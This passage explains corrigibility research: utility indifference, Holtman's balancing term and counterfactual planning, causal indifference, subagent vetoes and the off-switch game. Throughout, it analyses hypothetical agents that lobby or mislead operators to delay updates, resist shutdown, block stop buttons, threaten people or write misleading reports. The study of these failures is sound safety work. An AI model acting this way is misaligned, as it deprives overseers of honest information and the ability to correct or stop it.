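With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then changes over. With a lobbying power of 0.2, it lobbies once, in the sixth step. It builds one fewer petrol car and so loses 2, but the seventh step then earns 20 instead of 10. The extra 10 is worth 9 after a step's discount, so the agent gains 7 overall. The simulation moves in whole steps, so a delay of only a fifth of a step is enough to push the update past the seventh. Delaying it past the eighth would take five more acts of lobbying, which would lose more than another step of petrol production would add.

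At 0.6, the agent lobbies in twelve of the first fourteen steps and delays the update by eight steps. Before discounting, it gives up 24 in reward and gains 80. At 1.0, each act of lobbying delays the update by one full step. The agent works normally for five steps and then lobbies almost continuously, so the update arrives only after the last step, when it no longer matters. At 5.0, four acts are enough to prevent the update.

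The agent with the most influence therefore lobbies less often than the agent at 0.6. A supervisor who counted acts of lobbying would think it was better behaved, even though its people never get the change they wanted. Testing whether the agent obeys an update wouldn't expose the problem either, because the agent switches to electric cars at once in every run where the update arrives before the factory closes.

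### Choosing the later reward by hand

One remedy is to change the rewards so that the agent loses nothing when the update comes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tests this by fixing the lobbying power at 0.6 and varying the reward for each electric car built after the update. At 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the agent lobbies to delay the update. At 2.0 it stops lobbying, because an electric car after the update is worth as much as a petrol car before it. At 2.5 it starts to lobby for an earlier update, and at 3.0 it does so from the first step.

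The designers would have to build this exact number into the agent before switching it on. Outside a simple simulation this is impractical, as is fixing the value of shutdown in advance, because they can't know how much the agent will be able to earn. The people could instead choose the number when they press the button, but the agent could then lobby them about it.

### The balancing term

Holtman's solution is to have the agent calculate the compensation itself when the update arrives. This is a form of utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues had already tried in the shutdown button model.

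The 2020 design has two layers of reward. The *payload* reward function is whatever people last uploaded, such as the one that favours petrol cars. The *container* reward function is built in and never changes during the agent's life. At each step it uses the current payload function to calculate the agent's reward. Without a correction, the agent could gain not only by delaying an update but also, as Holtman points out, by manipulating people into uploading a payload function that gives a larger or even infinite reward at every step.

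Let *i* be the current payload function and *p* the one from the previous step. Let *x* be the rest of the world, including what the people think and the physical state of the terminal, and let *x*′ be the same one step later. The container reward is

- *i*(*x*, *x*′) if *i* = *p*
- *i*(*x*, *x*′) + *V*ₚ − *V*ᵢ if *i* ≠ *p*.

*V*ₚ is the expected utility, from this point on, of an agent that permanently pursues the old function *p*, and *V*ᵢ is the same quantity for the new function *i*. The balancing term, *V*ₚ − *V*ᵢ, consists of a bonus and a penalty, as in the earlier compensation.

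Holtman illustrates this with a run of three steps. If no update comes, the agent earns 20 in each step, which comes to 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2 after the 0.9 discount. If the update comes after the first step, the cars bring in 20 + 9 + 8.1 = 37.1. The balancing term then adds the 34.2 that petrol cars would have earned in the last two steps and subtracts the 17.1 that electric cars will earn. The total is again 54.2, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the update.

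With the term in place, the agent did not lobby at any of the eight tested levels of lobbying power, from 0.0 to 5.0. In every run, it made petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric cars after the update, as it did in the run with no lobbying power.

An appendix to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tests the older compensation from Soares and colleagues in the same factory, where it does worse. That formula uses the average outcome given that nobody presses the button, but the simulated agent knows for certain that the people will press it, so the average is undefined, like a division by zero. When the simulator used zero instead, the agent kept lobbying. A version without the "given" conditions prevented lobbying at powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but from 1.0 upwards the agent lobbied for an *earlier* press. This version went back one step and scored the last batch of cars under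 both reward functions. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the first and −18 under the second, so the agent got a bonus of 36, which the discount made more valuable the earlier it came. Holtman's term avoids this because it starts counting at the moment of the change.

The balancing term removes only the gain that comes through the instruction itself. In another run, an agent with the balancing term can also press or disable the button directly. It does neither if that would reduce the step's output by 1%, is indifferent if output would stay the same, and presses or disables the button if output would rise by 1%. Lobbying should follow the same rule. For example, an advertising campaign that sold more petrol cars and also happened to change the people's minds about the update would be worthwhile to the agent for its sales alone.

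The layer doesn't protect the people from their own mistakes either. Holtman imagines that they later switch back to petrol cars, which raises the risk of runaway global warming. The agent accepts this second update as it did the first, because the design is meant to leave the people in control.

### Two properties that Holtman proved

Holtman proved two properties of the agent with the safety layer. The first, S1, holds if the terminal correctly reports the previous payload function:

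π\*ₛₗ(*s*) = π\*ᵢ(*s*) for every state *s*.

The left side is the action that the agent with the safety layer takes in state *s*. The right side is the action of an agent that permanently pursues the current payload function *i*, so the agent with the safety layer always acts as if its current goal will never change.

The proof works backwards from the end of the run. When an update arrives, *V*ₚ and *V*ᵢ depend only on the situation at that moment. Nothing the agent does next can alter them, so they don't affect its choice of action, and it simply follows the new function. Its expected utility from then on is what the new function will bring plus the balancing term:

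*V*ᵢ + (*V*ₚ − *V*ᵢ) = *V*ₚ.

This is the value the old function would have given from the same point. Before the update, the agent therefore plans as though the old function will apply permanently.

The second property, S2, concerns who or what controls the terminal. Take two worlds that are alike except for the process that produces future signals from the terminal. S2 states that

π\*¹ₛₗ(*s*) = π\*²ₛₗ(*s*) for every state *s*,

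where 1 and 2 label the two worlds. It also needs a shielding condition, under which the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If the warehouse agent had this property, it would make no difference to its actions whether the orders at the terminal came from a careful operator or from the toss of a coin.

S1 and S2 hold for every world that fits the model, so they are much more general than the eight runs in the factory. But they describe only the agent's attitude to the signal. The people who send the signal are also part of *x*, the rest of the world, and they can affect the agent's output in other ways.

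### The people attack the factory

Holtman built a second world to show what this can lead to. It has the same cars, rewards and lobbying, but the people can now respond if the agent ignores them. If they update the payload function and the factory keeps building petrol cars, they try the terminal again without success, conclude that something has broken, and attack the factory. The attack permanently disables equipment needed for petrol cars but not the equipment for electric cars. The people normally attack after three steps of unwanted petrol production, though the agent can delay them by lobbying.

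The agent with the safety layer never ignores an update, so the attack never happens. Even so, the agent starts to lobby again at some levels of power:

| Lobbying power | Does the agent lobby before the update? |
|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.2, 0.3 | No |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | Yes |
| 1.0, 2.0, 5.0 | No |

The cause is *V*ₚ, the part of the balancing term that measures what the old function would have been worth. To calculate it, the agent simulates a virtual future in which an agent devoted to petrol cars takes its place and ignores the terminal. The people in that future have still used the terminal, so when they see petrol cars coming out of the factory, they decide that it is faulty and attack it. The attack lowers *V*ₚ and therefore the agent's compensation. Postponing the real update also postpones the virtual attack, so the agent lobbies real people to delay the update.

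Holtman also prints the virtual runs, which suggest why only intermediate power has this effect. After the update, the virtual agent can also lobby to delay the attack. At a power of 0.2 or 0.3, only a few acts of lobbying are worthwhile, and there is time for them between the update and the attack. At 1.0, each act takes one step and delays the attack by one step, so the virtual agent can keep delaying it until the factory closes. At 0.8, each act delays the attack by only four-fifths of a step, so the virtual agent's three-step lead runs out after about 15 steps, but 19 steps remain after the sixth. The agent can cover the remaining steps only by lobbying before the update.

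Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. The virtual runs make this less reassuring. The powerful agent leaves the real people alone because it calculates as if it could later talk them out of an attack. If it could influence them only before the update, greater power might not remove its incentive to do so.

When Holtman announced the paper online, a commenter described a similar problem. If people use a terminal and nothing happens, they will try to fix the robot, so a robot that predicts this has a reason to avoid situations where anyone uses the terminal. Holtman said this was the leftover incentive from the second world, and that it doesn't come from machine learning, since even an agent with nothing left to learn has it.

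The second world also shows that the formal requirements for corrigibility are incomplete. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* aims to satisfy the five requirements of Soares and colleagues and a sixth of its own. A later version acknowledges that an agent proven to meet all six may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". The 2020 paper does not settle whether designers can ever remove this incentive in every real case.

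### Bureaucratic blindness

An agent with property S1 plans as if no update will come, even when it can predict the exact step at which one will. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that grants subsidies for solar panels. The civil servants may know that the policy has failed and will end on a certain date, but they keep approving applications until then. Many companies also tell project teams to leave the risk of cancellation out of their plans. A team that follows this rule doesn't lobby management to keep the project, so management stays in control.

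Because the agent with the balancing term does not plan for the update, it can waste a step of work. In one simulation, it can stop production for a single step to build extra equipment, which raises output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. If this option comes up in the sixth step, the agent takes it, but the update arrives immediately afterwards and the equipment is never used. An agent without the balancing term builds the equipment only if it can make up the lost production before the update.

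Neglect can do more harm than waste. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks down at step 10 unless the agent maintains it at step 3. The blind agent skips the maintenance because it plans to build petrol cars for ever. It obeys the update after step 6 and builds electric cars until the equipment fails, then does nothing for the rest of the run. The people still control the agent's goal, but the agent can no longer build the cars they want.

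The 2019 paper's sixth requirement deals with this problem. The agent must maintain whatever it will need to carry out a later instruction. Holtman meets this requirement with a penalty of 10,000 that applies if the agent loses the ability to earn at least 5 from electric cars. The agent then does the maintenance and still doesn't lobby. But the penalty protects only the ability to build electric cars. If the people might one day want paperclips, they have to list that possibility too, or include a wide range of products in the penalty.

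Another way to reduce the blindness is to weaken the balancing term. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tries this on an agent that can build a second petrol line with its own controller. With the full term, the agent is indifferent to whether it will be able to stop the second line. When the term is multiplied by 0.9, the agent's plans take some account of the update, and it builds only a line that it can stop. But it also begins to lobby again, because the information that would make it prepare for an update also gives it a reason to delay the update.

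### An all-knowing agent and predictable people

The simulated agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator, so it never makes a mistake about its world. The runs are therefore good evidence about incentives, because confusion or poor training cannot explain any lobbying that occurs. A single run can also refute a general claim, and the run in the second world refutes the claim that S1 and S2 together rule out lobbying.

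Because the model is so simple, the runs show little about how real systems would treat real people. The people in the factory can't notice that they are being lobbied, become suspicious or talk to each other about it. Their resistance is part of the single number *L*, which stays the same however often the agent lobbies. The model also doesn't specify what the agent tells them. An honest report on the cost of batteries and a false one would both appear as `>` if they delayed the decision equally, so the runs can't show whether the balancing term would preserve the advice that a good operator needs.

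The results also depend on the agent keeping its reward function. In the 2019 simulations, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will replace its balancing term with zero. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies against the update. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. If the penalty is too high, the agent would devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, and anyone who threatened to alter its reward function could extort cars from it.

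An agent that has to learn about its world may have other reasons to influence people. Holtman considers a learning agent whose reward function penalises uncertain output. Since unpredictable people make its output uncertain, the agent has an incentive to pressure them into more predictable behaviour. This pressure applies to everything they do that could affect the agent, except their use of the terminal. Holtman answers that people can use the terminal to change the penalty if the pressure threatens their freedom or dignity. This works only if they can still recognise the pressure and object to it.

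## Making the agent plan as if its instructions were fixed

The balancing term in the car factory keeps the instruction signal in the agent's calculations and adjusts the agent's score so that it loses nothing when the signal changes. Designers can instead remove the signal from the calculations. The agent then plans for an imagined world where its actions cannot change its instructions, or where a change would not affect its score, and carries out that plan in the real world. The real links between its actions and its instructions remain, so the operator can still watch the work, form a judgement and type an order.

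### Two agents with an input terminal

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops this approach for an agent that learns while it runs. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to build a model of how events will unfold, which Holtman calls the planning world. It finds the best action in the planning world and takes that action in reality. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world wrong about one thing, whereas most designers would make it as accurate as possible.

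Holtman compares two agents that differ only in their planning worlds. Both have a terminal where people can upload a new reward function when they find a fault in the old one. For example, people who want an agent to make humans happy might first reward it for every smiling human and later exclude smiles caused by drugs.

The first agent predicts its future instructions as well as it can, and it scores each step of its plan with the reward function it expects to receive from the terminal at that step. It starts with a function that gives 1 for each new paperclip. It can either make 10 paperclips or use its machinery to enter a new function at the terminal. The new function gives 10^10000 at every step, whatever happens.

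The second agent scores every step of its plan with the function it has now. In the diagram of the agent's planning world, Holtman redraws the arrow to each future step's reward so that it starts at the current signal instead of that step's signal. Holtman also deletes the arrows that would let future signals inform the agent's later actions. The signal can still change in the planning world, but the change doesn't affect any reward.

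| Action | First agent's reward, now and next step | Second agent's reward, now and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10, then up to 10 | 10, then up to 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0, then 10^10000 | 0, then up to 10 |

The first agent enters the function, while the second makes paperclips. The first agent also has a reason to fight anyone who tries to stop it, because even a 1% chance of winning is worth 10^9998 to it.

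The second agent still follows orders because it makes a new plan at every step. If people upload a function that rewards staples, the next plan starts from that function and the agent makes staples.

According to Holtman, the second agent behaves exactly like the earlier agent with the balancing term. It therefore has the same bureaucratic blindness and lobbies in the same circumstances. Its advantage is that designers can check it by eye. Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if its expected utility in the planning world stays the same however that variable behaves. This is true whenever no chain of arrows runs from a decision through the variable to a reward. Holtman needed long proofs to establish the corresponding property for the balancing term.

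### The signal in the computer and the atoms outside it

This indifference applies only to the digital value inside the agent's computer. The terminal's keys, casing and cable are part of the rest of the world, and so is the person who types. The agent's rewards still depend on that world because it contains the paperclips.

Holtman had drawn this boundary in 2020 with C2, the shielding condition behind property S2. With *i*, *p*, *x* and *x*′ as in the balancing term and *a* for the agent's action, C2 requires that, for any two pairs of stored instructions,

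P(*x*′ | *i*₁, *p*₁, *x*, *a*) = P(*x*′ | *i*₂, *p*₂, *x*, *a*).

C2 means that swapping the instruction stored in the computer for another would change nothing outside it unless the agent acted differently. A status lamp wired to the stored value would break this condition, because the lamp is part of the outside world, but a lamp wired to the terminal's cable would not, even though the cable almost always carries the same value. Holtman found C2 surprisingly hard to express in ordinary language and to relate to physical things, and saw this as a reason to doubt whether anyone could build an agent that cleanly matches the one in the model.

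An agent can therefore be indifferent to the signal and still take the terminal apart. It could use the terminal for spare parts if its sensors break, or turn the metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap metal closer by, so that the agent always has an easier source. Nobody writes the planning world by hand, so the designers have to make these arrangements in the real world and count on the agent's learning system to model them.

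To help protect the equipment, Holtman also suggests putting burglar sensors around the agent's computer and the sensor that counts its paperclips. The designers cap the reward for each step, which limits the agent's total reward to some amount *B*, and they deduct 200 × *B* for each step in which the burglar sensors detect something entering the protected zone. Suppose the agent finds a way in that has a 99% chance of escaping notice. The 1% chance of detection still lowers its expected reward by 2 × *B*, which is more than it could ever gain. But a very high penalty gives the agent a reason to spend resources defending the zone, and Holtman warns that those defences could endanger bystanders.

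These measures work for a terminal because its value to the agent is easy to replace and a sensor can detect an intruder. But a warehouse operator may control budgets, passwords and staff that the agent cannot get elsewhere, and no sensor can reliably detect when someone has talked the operator into handing them over.

### Planning for both states of the button

Holtman's second agent treats its current instruction as permanent, so it does not prepare for a new one. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) examines a design called causal indifference, in which the agent does prepare for a new instruction.

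The design uses the same two utilities as the shutdown button model, with *N* for normal work and *S* for shutdown. The button can go down only at one particular time. Out of the AI's sight, a three-sided die decides whether a hidden mechanism interferes with it:

- With a very small probability ε, the mechanism holds the button up, even if someone pushes it.
- With the same small probability ε, it pulls the button down, even if nobody touches it.
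- Otherwise it does nothing, and the button responds to force as usual.

The AI gets *N* in the first case, *S* in the second and nothing in the third, although the third is almost certain to happen. Apart from the factor ε, which does not affect the ranking of plans, its score is

*q* × E[*N* | do(not pressed)] + (1 − *q*) × E[*S* | do(pressed)].

Here do(pressed) means that something from outside sets the button to "pressed" without changing anything that happened before. The designers choose the weight *q*, for example one half.

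The AI has no reason to push the button or stop anyone from pushing it, because pushing it makes no difference in the cases the AI counts. Until the button's state is settled, the AI pursues a mixture of the two goals. Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knew which goal applied.

Causal indifference fixes several faults of the compensation that Soares and colleagues studied. In one, called managing the news, the agent built an arm to press the button whenever its coin landed tails. With do(not pressed), the average still includes the tails cases and is 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to build it.

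A second fault was that the agent on the building site would not give up even a tiny amount of normal utility to make its machinery stoppable. Suppose that a stopping mechanism reduces *N* by 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units of *S* after a press. With *q* at one half, fitting the mechanism changes the causally indifferent agent's score by −0.5 + 50 = 49.5, so it fits the mechanism. With *q* at 0.999, however, the change is −0.999 + 0.1 = −0.899, so the agent leaves the machinery unstoppable. Taylor noted that a *q* very close to 1 turns the design into a variant of utility indifference.

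Causal indifference also works when the agent is certain what the operator will do. In Holtman's factory, the people were certain to press the button, so the average given no press was undefined. Causal indifference avoids this problem because an agent can always calculate what would happen if something held the button up.

Carey and Everitt state the improvement as a theorem. The older compensation works only if the agent can still obey after whatever first action it chose, because nothing in its plan gives it a reason to keep that ability. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exists. If the penalty for ignoring a shutdown request is large enough, the agent obeys even a request that would never have arisen under its own plan. The theorem also requires that the agent's best plans leave the operator vigilant, meaning that the operator asks for shutdown whenever shutdown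 would be better given what they know. Carey and Everitt assume this condition and do not derive it.

### People who find that the button has failed

The two problems in Taylor's title both come from the rare cases that the AI plans for. In those cases, the state of the button does not depend on whether anyone pushed it. The AI therefore accepts bad bets. Suppose the operator pushes the button half the time, and someone offers the AI a bet in which it gives up 10 parcels and receives 100 if the operator pushes the button and the button stays up. In the cases where the AI counts parcels, the hidden mechanism always holds the button up, so the AI values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 parcels. In reality the button works, and the AI loses 10 parcels almost every time.

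The second problem affects the operator. If people push a button and it stays up, they will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs (Taylor's example) or cutting the power. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the operator pushes the button half the time, and an operator who finds it stuck cuts the power, which reduces the value to 2. In the cases where something holds the button up, the AI then expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If persuading the operator never to cut the power reduces the value by only 0.5, the AI expects 9.5 in those cases instead. It therefore manipulates the real operator, even though the real button would have worked. An operator who trusts the AI this much may also press the button less often.

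Taylor considered telling people not to use other means if the button fails, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic. Taylor would have preferred a form of indifference that did not rely on such imagined cases, but was unsure whether one exists.

The incentive resembles the one in Holtman's second toy world, where the agent lobbied real people because of an attack that happened only in its calculations. It also affects a safety measure considered elsewhere in the 2021 paper, in which designers edit the planning world to give its people powerful weapons, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. Holtman warns that this might make matters worse when the agent has the rewired terminal. Better-armed people would do more damage when they found their terminal dead, so the agent would have more reason to manipulate the real people beforehand.

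*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, an online post, traces the same difficulty to the event the AI is made indifferent to. If the AI is indifferent to whether a change to its utility succeeds, it treats a successful change like a world where humans try to make the change and fail. After failing, the humans try again, try to shut the AI down, or panic. Designers instead want the AI to be indifferent to what the humans *choose*. But the post notes that defining indifference this way brings back "infinite improbability drives", in which an agent makes unlikely events count as likely by tying them to the humans' choice, much as the arm did with the coin.

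### Two subagents with a veto each

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) divides the AI into two subagents, or internal decision-makers, one for each state of the shutdown button. One subagent pursues normal work and plans as though the button will certainly stay up. The other pursues shutdown and plans as though the button will certainly go down. The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. Otherwise, it takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

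Wentworth and Lorell expect the two subagents to make a deal before the button's state is known. Each is certain what that state will be, so each agrees to give the other full control if it turns out to be wrong. After the button's state is settled, the AI pursues only the goal that matches it. Before then, the AI can do nothing that either subagent considers worse than the default. If the first subagent proposes building a machine that would ignore the button, the second vetoes it. If people can press the button at any time, the AI needs one subagent for each possible time of the first press.

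Neither subagent should try to influence the button, since both believe that nothing they do can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as the least certain of their claims, because bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs might create such an incentive. They also list problems that the design leaves open:

- If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may be content with that and veto everything else.
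- Someone has to decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets.
- A subagent might break out and act independently instead of negotiating.
- The AI does not actively maintain the button or protect its operators. If an action happens to kill the operators as a side effect, the AI doesn't particularly care.

Commenters raised several more problems. One described an investment that costs 1 at the first step and returns 10 at every later step. The subagent that is certain of a shutdown after the first step expects only the loss, so it would veto a plan that the operators probably want. Someone replied that this depends on how the shutdown utility values those numbers. Another commenter thought that the subagents would have a reason to murder each other to remove the veto before anyone could press the button. A third pointed out that an AI with many possible instructions, such as building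 a power plant or baking a cake, would need an enormous number of subagents, any one of which could veto an action.

The bad bets also came up again. One suggested fix was to add a subagent with accurate beliefs, which would correct the AI's probabilities by trading on its internal bets. The proposer had no good argument about whether this subagent would bring back the incentive to influence the button. The same accurate beliefs that would prevent bad bets would also give the AI a reason to influence the operator.

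The comment most relevant to device-only protection is about access to the button. Both subagents' goals depend entirely on the button's state, so both want a reliable reading of it. People could spoil the reading by cutting a wire or standing in front of a camera. The commenter therefore expected the AI to want the button "in a high security vault, surrounded by sensors and no humans". That AI would protect the device better than a designer would, but its operator could never use it.

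### Perfect obedience and a harmed operator

In the cases so far, the agent influences people because of something odd in its imagined world, such as a stuck button or a dead terminal. Carey and Everitt give an example, their Example 25, that needs nothing of the kind. It has four steps:

1. A human operator either wants the AI to shut down or wants it to continue, with a probability of one half each.
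2. The AI decides whether to manipulate the operator.
3. Without manipulation, the operator asks for exactly what they want. An operator who wants a shutdown may fail to ask for one after being manipulated.
4. The AI receives the request and either shuts down or continues.

The AI has one reward for when the operator tells it to continue and another for when the operator asks it to shut down. Carey and Everitt tested both kinds of indifference. At the first decision, the agent with utility indifference chooses the action that gives the most reward assuming the operator will tell it to continue, which in this example is manipulation. At the second decision, it does whatever the operator asks.

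The causally indifferent agent adopts the same policy. It maximises

E[*R*₁ | do(continue)] + β × E[*R*₀ | do(shut down)],

where *R*₁ is the reward under a request to continue, *R*₀ is the reward under a request to shut down, and β is a positive weight. Manipulating and then obeying achieves the highest possible score, γ + 1 + β, where γ is another positive constant. The β most naturally comes from shutting down when told to, and γ + 1 from the task. The example requires γ to be above zero, which suggests that γ is the extra amount that manipulation adds to the task reward.

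Neither agent gains anything from a change in the request, because both plan as though the manipulation had no effect on it. In reality, the manipulation does affect the request. When the operator wants a shutdown and the manipulation works, the request becomes "continue", the AI obeys it, and the operator's utility is −4. If the manipulation succeeds with probability *w* against an operator who wants a shutdown, these cases contribute ½ × *w* × (−4) = −2*w* to the operator's expected utility. The other cases do not make up for this loss, and the total is −1/4. The operator would have done no worse if the AI had shut down.

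The theorem assumes that the agent's best plans leave the operator vigilant, and the result occurs because that assumption is false here. The device works correctly, and the AI never touches the signal and always follows it. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* attaches the same condition to its shutdown guarantee, under which an obedient and cautious system is certain not to harm its overseer only while the overseer is vigilant.

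Carey and Everitt chose the rewards so that manipulation would increase the agent's reward. Their example therefore refutes a general claim about indifference, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this, though some plausibly are. Suppose customers of the warehouse also read the shift report, and a rosy report brings in more orders. The agent would write a rosy report for the customers, and the operator would read it too.

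### What the agent gains by manipulating

An agent can manipulate its operator to change an instruction or for some other gain. The warehouse agent's calculation separates the two, because its gain is the value of making a halt less likely minus the parcels lost through the action itself. If an agent treats its instructions as fixed, it plans as if nothing could make a halt less likely, so it counts only the parcels the action itself loses or gains. It avoids manipulation that loses parcels, but it still gains from manipulation that saves or adds parcels. In the table, continuing is worth 600 parcels more than halting, as before, and the chance of a halt starts at one half.

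| Action | New chance of a halt | Cost or benefit | Gain with real chances | Gain with fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the leaning rack out of the report | 0.1 | costs 10 | 230 | −10 |
| Write "all racks sound" without inspecting them | 0.1 | saves 20 | 260 | 20 |
| Pressure the operator into giving up breaks to help pack | 0.5 | earns 30 | 30 | 30 |

Making the agent plan as if its instructions were fixed stops only the first of these. The second misleads the operator about the same danger and lowers the chance of a halt by the same amount, but the agent would do it even if it were certain which order was coming. Since both kinds of manipulation can have the same effect on the operator, the way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still act this way if the order were already settled.

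Manipulating people for another gain can also lead to tampering. Holtman describes an agent with an emergency stop button that has no effect in its planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to keep people from pressing it. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers threatening to kill everyone who does not help. If it predicts people's reactions correctly, it expects the threat to work better once it has blocked access to the button. Holtman calls this reason to block access an indirect incentive, because it comes entirely from the agent's need for labour.

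Holtman's answer relies partly on people, who should watch for such a move and press the button first. If the agent expects them to succeed every time, the incentive disappears. Another safeguard stops the agent automatically when its expected score rises above a set limit, which might catch a plan for successful coercion before the agent takes the first step. The first defence works only if operators recognise what is happening, and the second only if the plan would bring unusually large gains, so a misleading sentence in a shift report that saves 20 parcels would probably escape both.

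Fixing the instructions also gives the agent no reason to be candid. Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference prepares an agent for shutdown but does not lead it to inform the human properly. A causally indifferent warehouse agent would make sure its robots could stop safely, but it would skip the ten-minute warning about the leaning rack, as the agent with the older compensation would.

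## The off-switch game: treating the human's choice as evidence

An agent that is indifferent to its orders has no reason to want them to be accurate. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a reason to want an honest order. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that its plan is bad.

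### Three moves and one unknown

The robot is considering a single action, such as running a packing line at double speed. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U* but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. It moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the human, and the result is worth *U*.
- It switches itself off, and the result is worth 0.
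- It tells the human what it would like to do and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot's payoff is always the human's payoff. The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine pursues a person's goal and has to learn that goal from what the person does.

A faultless human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore keeps all the good cases and turns all the bad ones into 0:

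E[wait] = P(*U* ≥ 0) × E[*U* | *U* ≥ 0].

Acting at once keeps the bad cases too, and switching off gives up the good ones, so

E[wait] − E[act] = P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

E[wait] − E[off] = P(*U* ≥ 0) × E[*U* | *U* ≥ 0].

Neither difference can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the other moves. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative (Theorem 1 of the paper).

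Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching off gives 0, and waiting for the human gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, because the human would switch it off if the action were bad, which avoids an expected loss of 4. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does better by waiting, which gives 9.9, than by acting, which gives 9.8.

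### Swaying a faultless human

Now suppose the robot could persuade the human to turn each refusal into an approval with probability *m*. A faultless human refuses only when the action is worth −10, so the robot's expected utility falls from 6 to 6 − 4*m*. If the persuasion always works, the robot gets 2, the same as if it had never asked. Persuading the human to refuse good actions also lowers its expected utility, since that replaces 10 with 0.

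The model's main achievement is to give the robot a reason not to suppress a refusal. In the off-switch game, a refusal means that continuing would do harm, so suppressing it would defeat the robot's own purpose. The warehouse agent gained 230 parcels by trimming its report because it took the value of continuing as given and treated a halt as a pure loss. With the off-switch model, designers do not have to define manipulation or calculate compensation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the shutdown button model of Soares and colleagues, where the best result was an agent indifferent to whether it was shut down.

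The result holds only if the robot is unsure of *U*. Benavoli et al. (2025), in *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game*, modelled a human with limited rationality who sends messages to an AI, and again found that the AI leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. The human's choice must also depend on *U*. If the robot treats that choice as a random event that allows the action with a fixed probability *p*, waiting is worth *p* × 2 in the example, and the robot does at least as well by acting.

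None of the robot's three moves acts on the human's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat preventing a switch-off "by whatever means" as equivalent to acting at once, so the game covers persuasion that is certain to succeed. But the human already knows what the action is worth, and the rules require the robot to announce its plan truthfully. The game has no equivalent of the shift report. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds moves that let the robot block or cause its own shutdown, but they set the shutdown variable directly, so they represent tampering rather than persuasion.

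The game also holds the human's preferences fixed. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot's proposal might change what the human wants, and that the robot might have an incentive to make those wants easier to satisfy. In the worked example, suppose the robot could change the human's preferences so that an action otherwise worth −10 became worth +10, and that it judged the action by the new preferences. It would then expect 10 instead of 6. The human would approve every time, correctly by the new preferences, so an off switch would give no protection.

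### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong verdict with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*.

Waiting is worth 4 at *q* = 0.2 and 2 at *q* = 0.4, the same as acting. Above 0.4, the robot does better without the human's verdict. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *q*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). A robot inclined to act therefore asks first only if *q* < 1 − *p*, that is, if the human is less likely to give a wrong verdict than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan stops asking once the human's error rate passes 1%.

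Errors also bring back the incentive to manipulate. If persuasion turns a refusal into an approval with probability *m*, the robot's expected utility now changes by *m* × (10*q* − 4). Persuasion therefore lowers the robot's expected utility when *q* is below 0.4 and raises it when *q* is above 0.4, the same threshold as for bypassing the human. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and engineers have sealed the switch, so the robot cannot act without approval. Waiting honestly is worth 1. Talking the human into approving whatever the robot proposes is worth 2, the same as breaking the seal, so protecting only the device removes none of the robot's potential gain.

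Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. This human lets the action proceed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the better of the other two moves is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

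The slope is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as *U* rises, and a correction is a verdict that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice tracks *U*. The second is what it would expect to lose if the off switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. In their example, the second term outweighs the first when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would provide little evidence about the driving.

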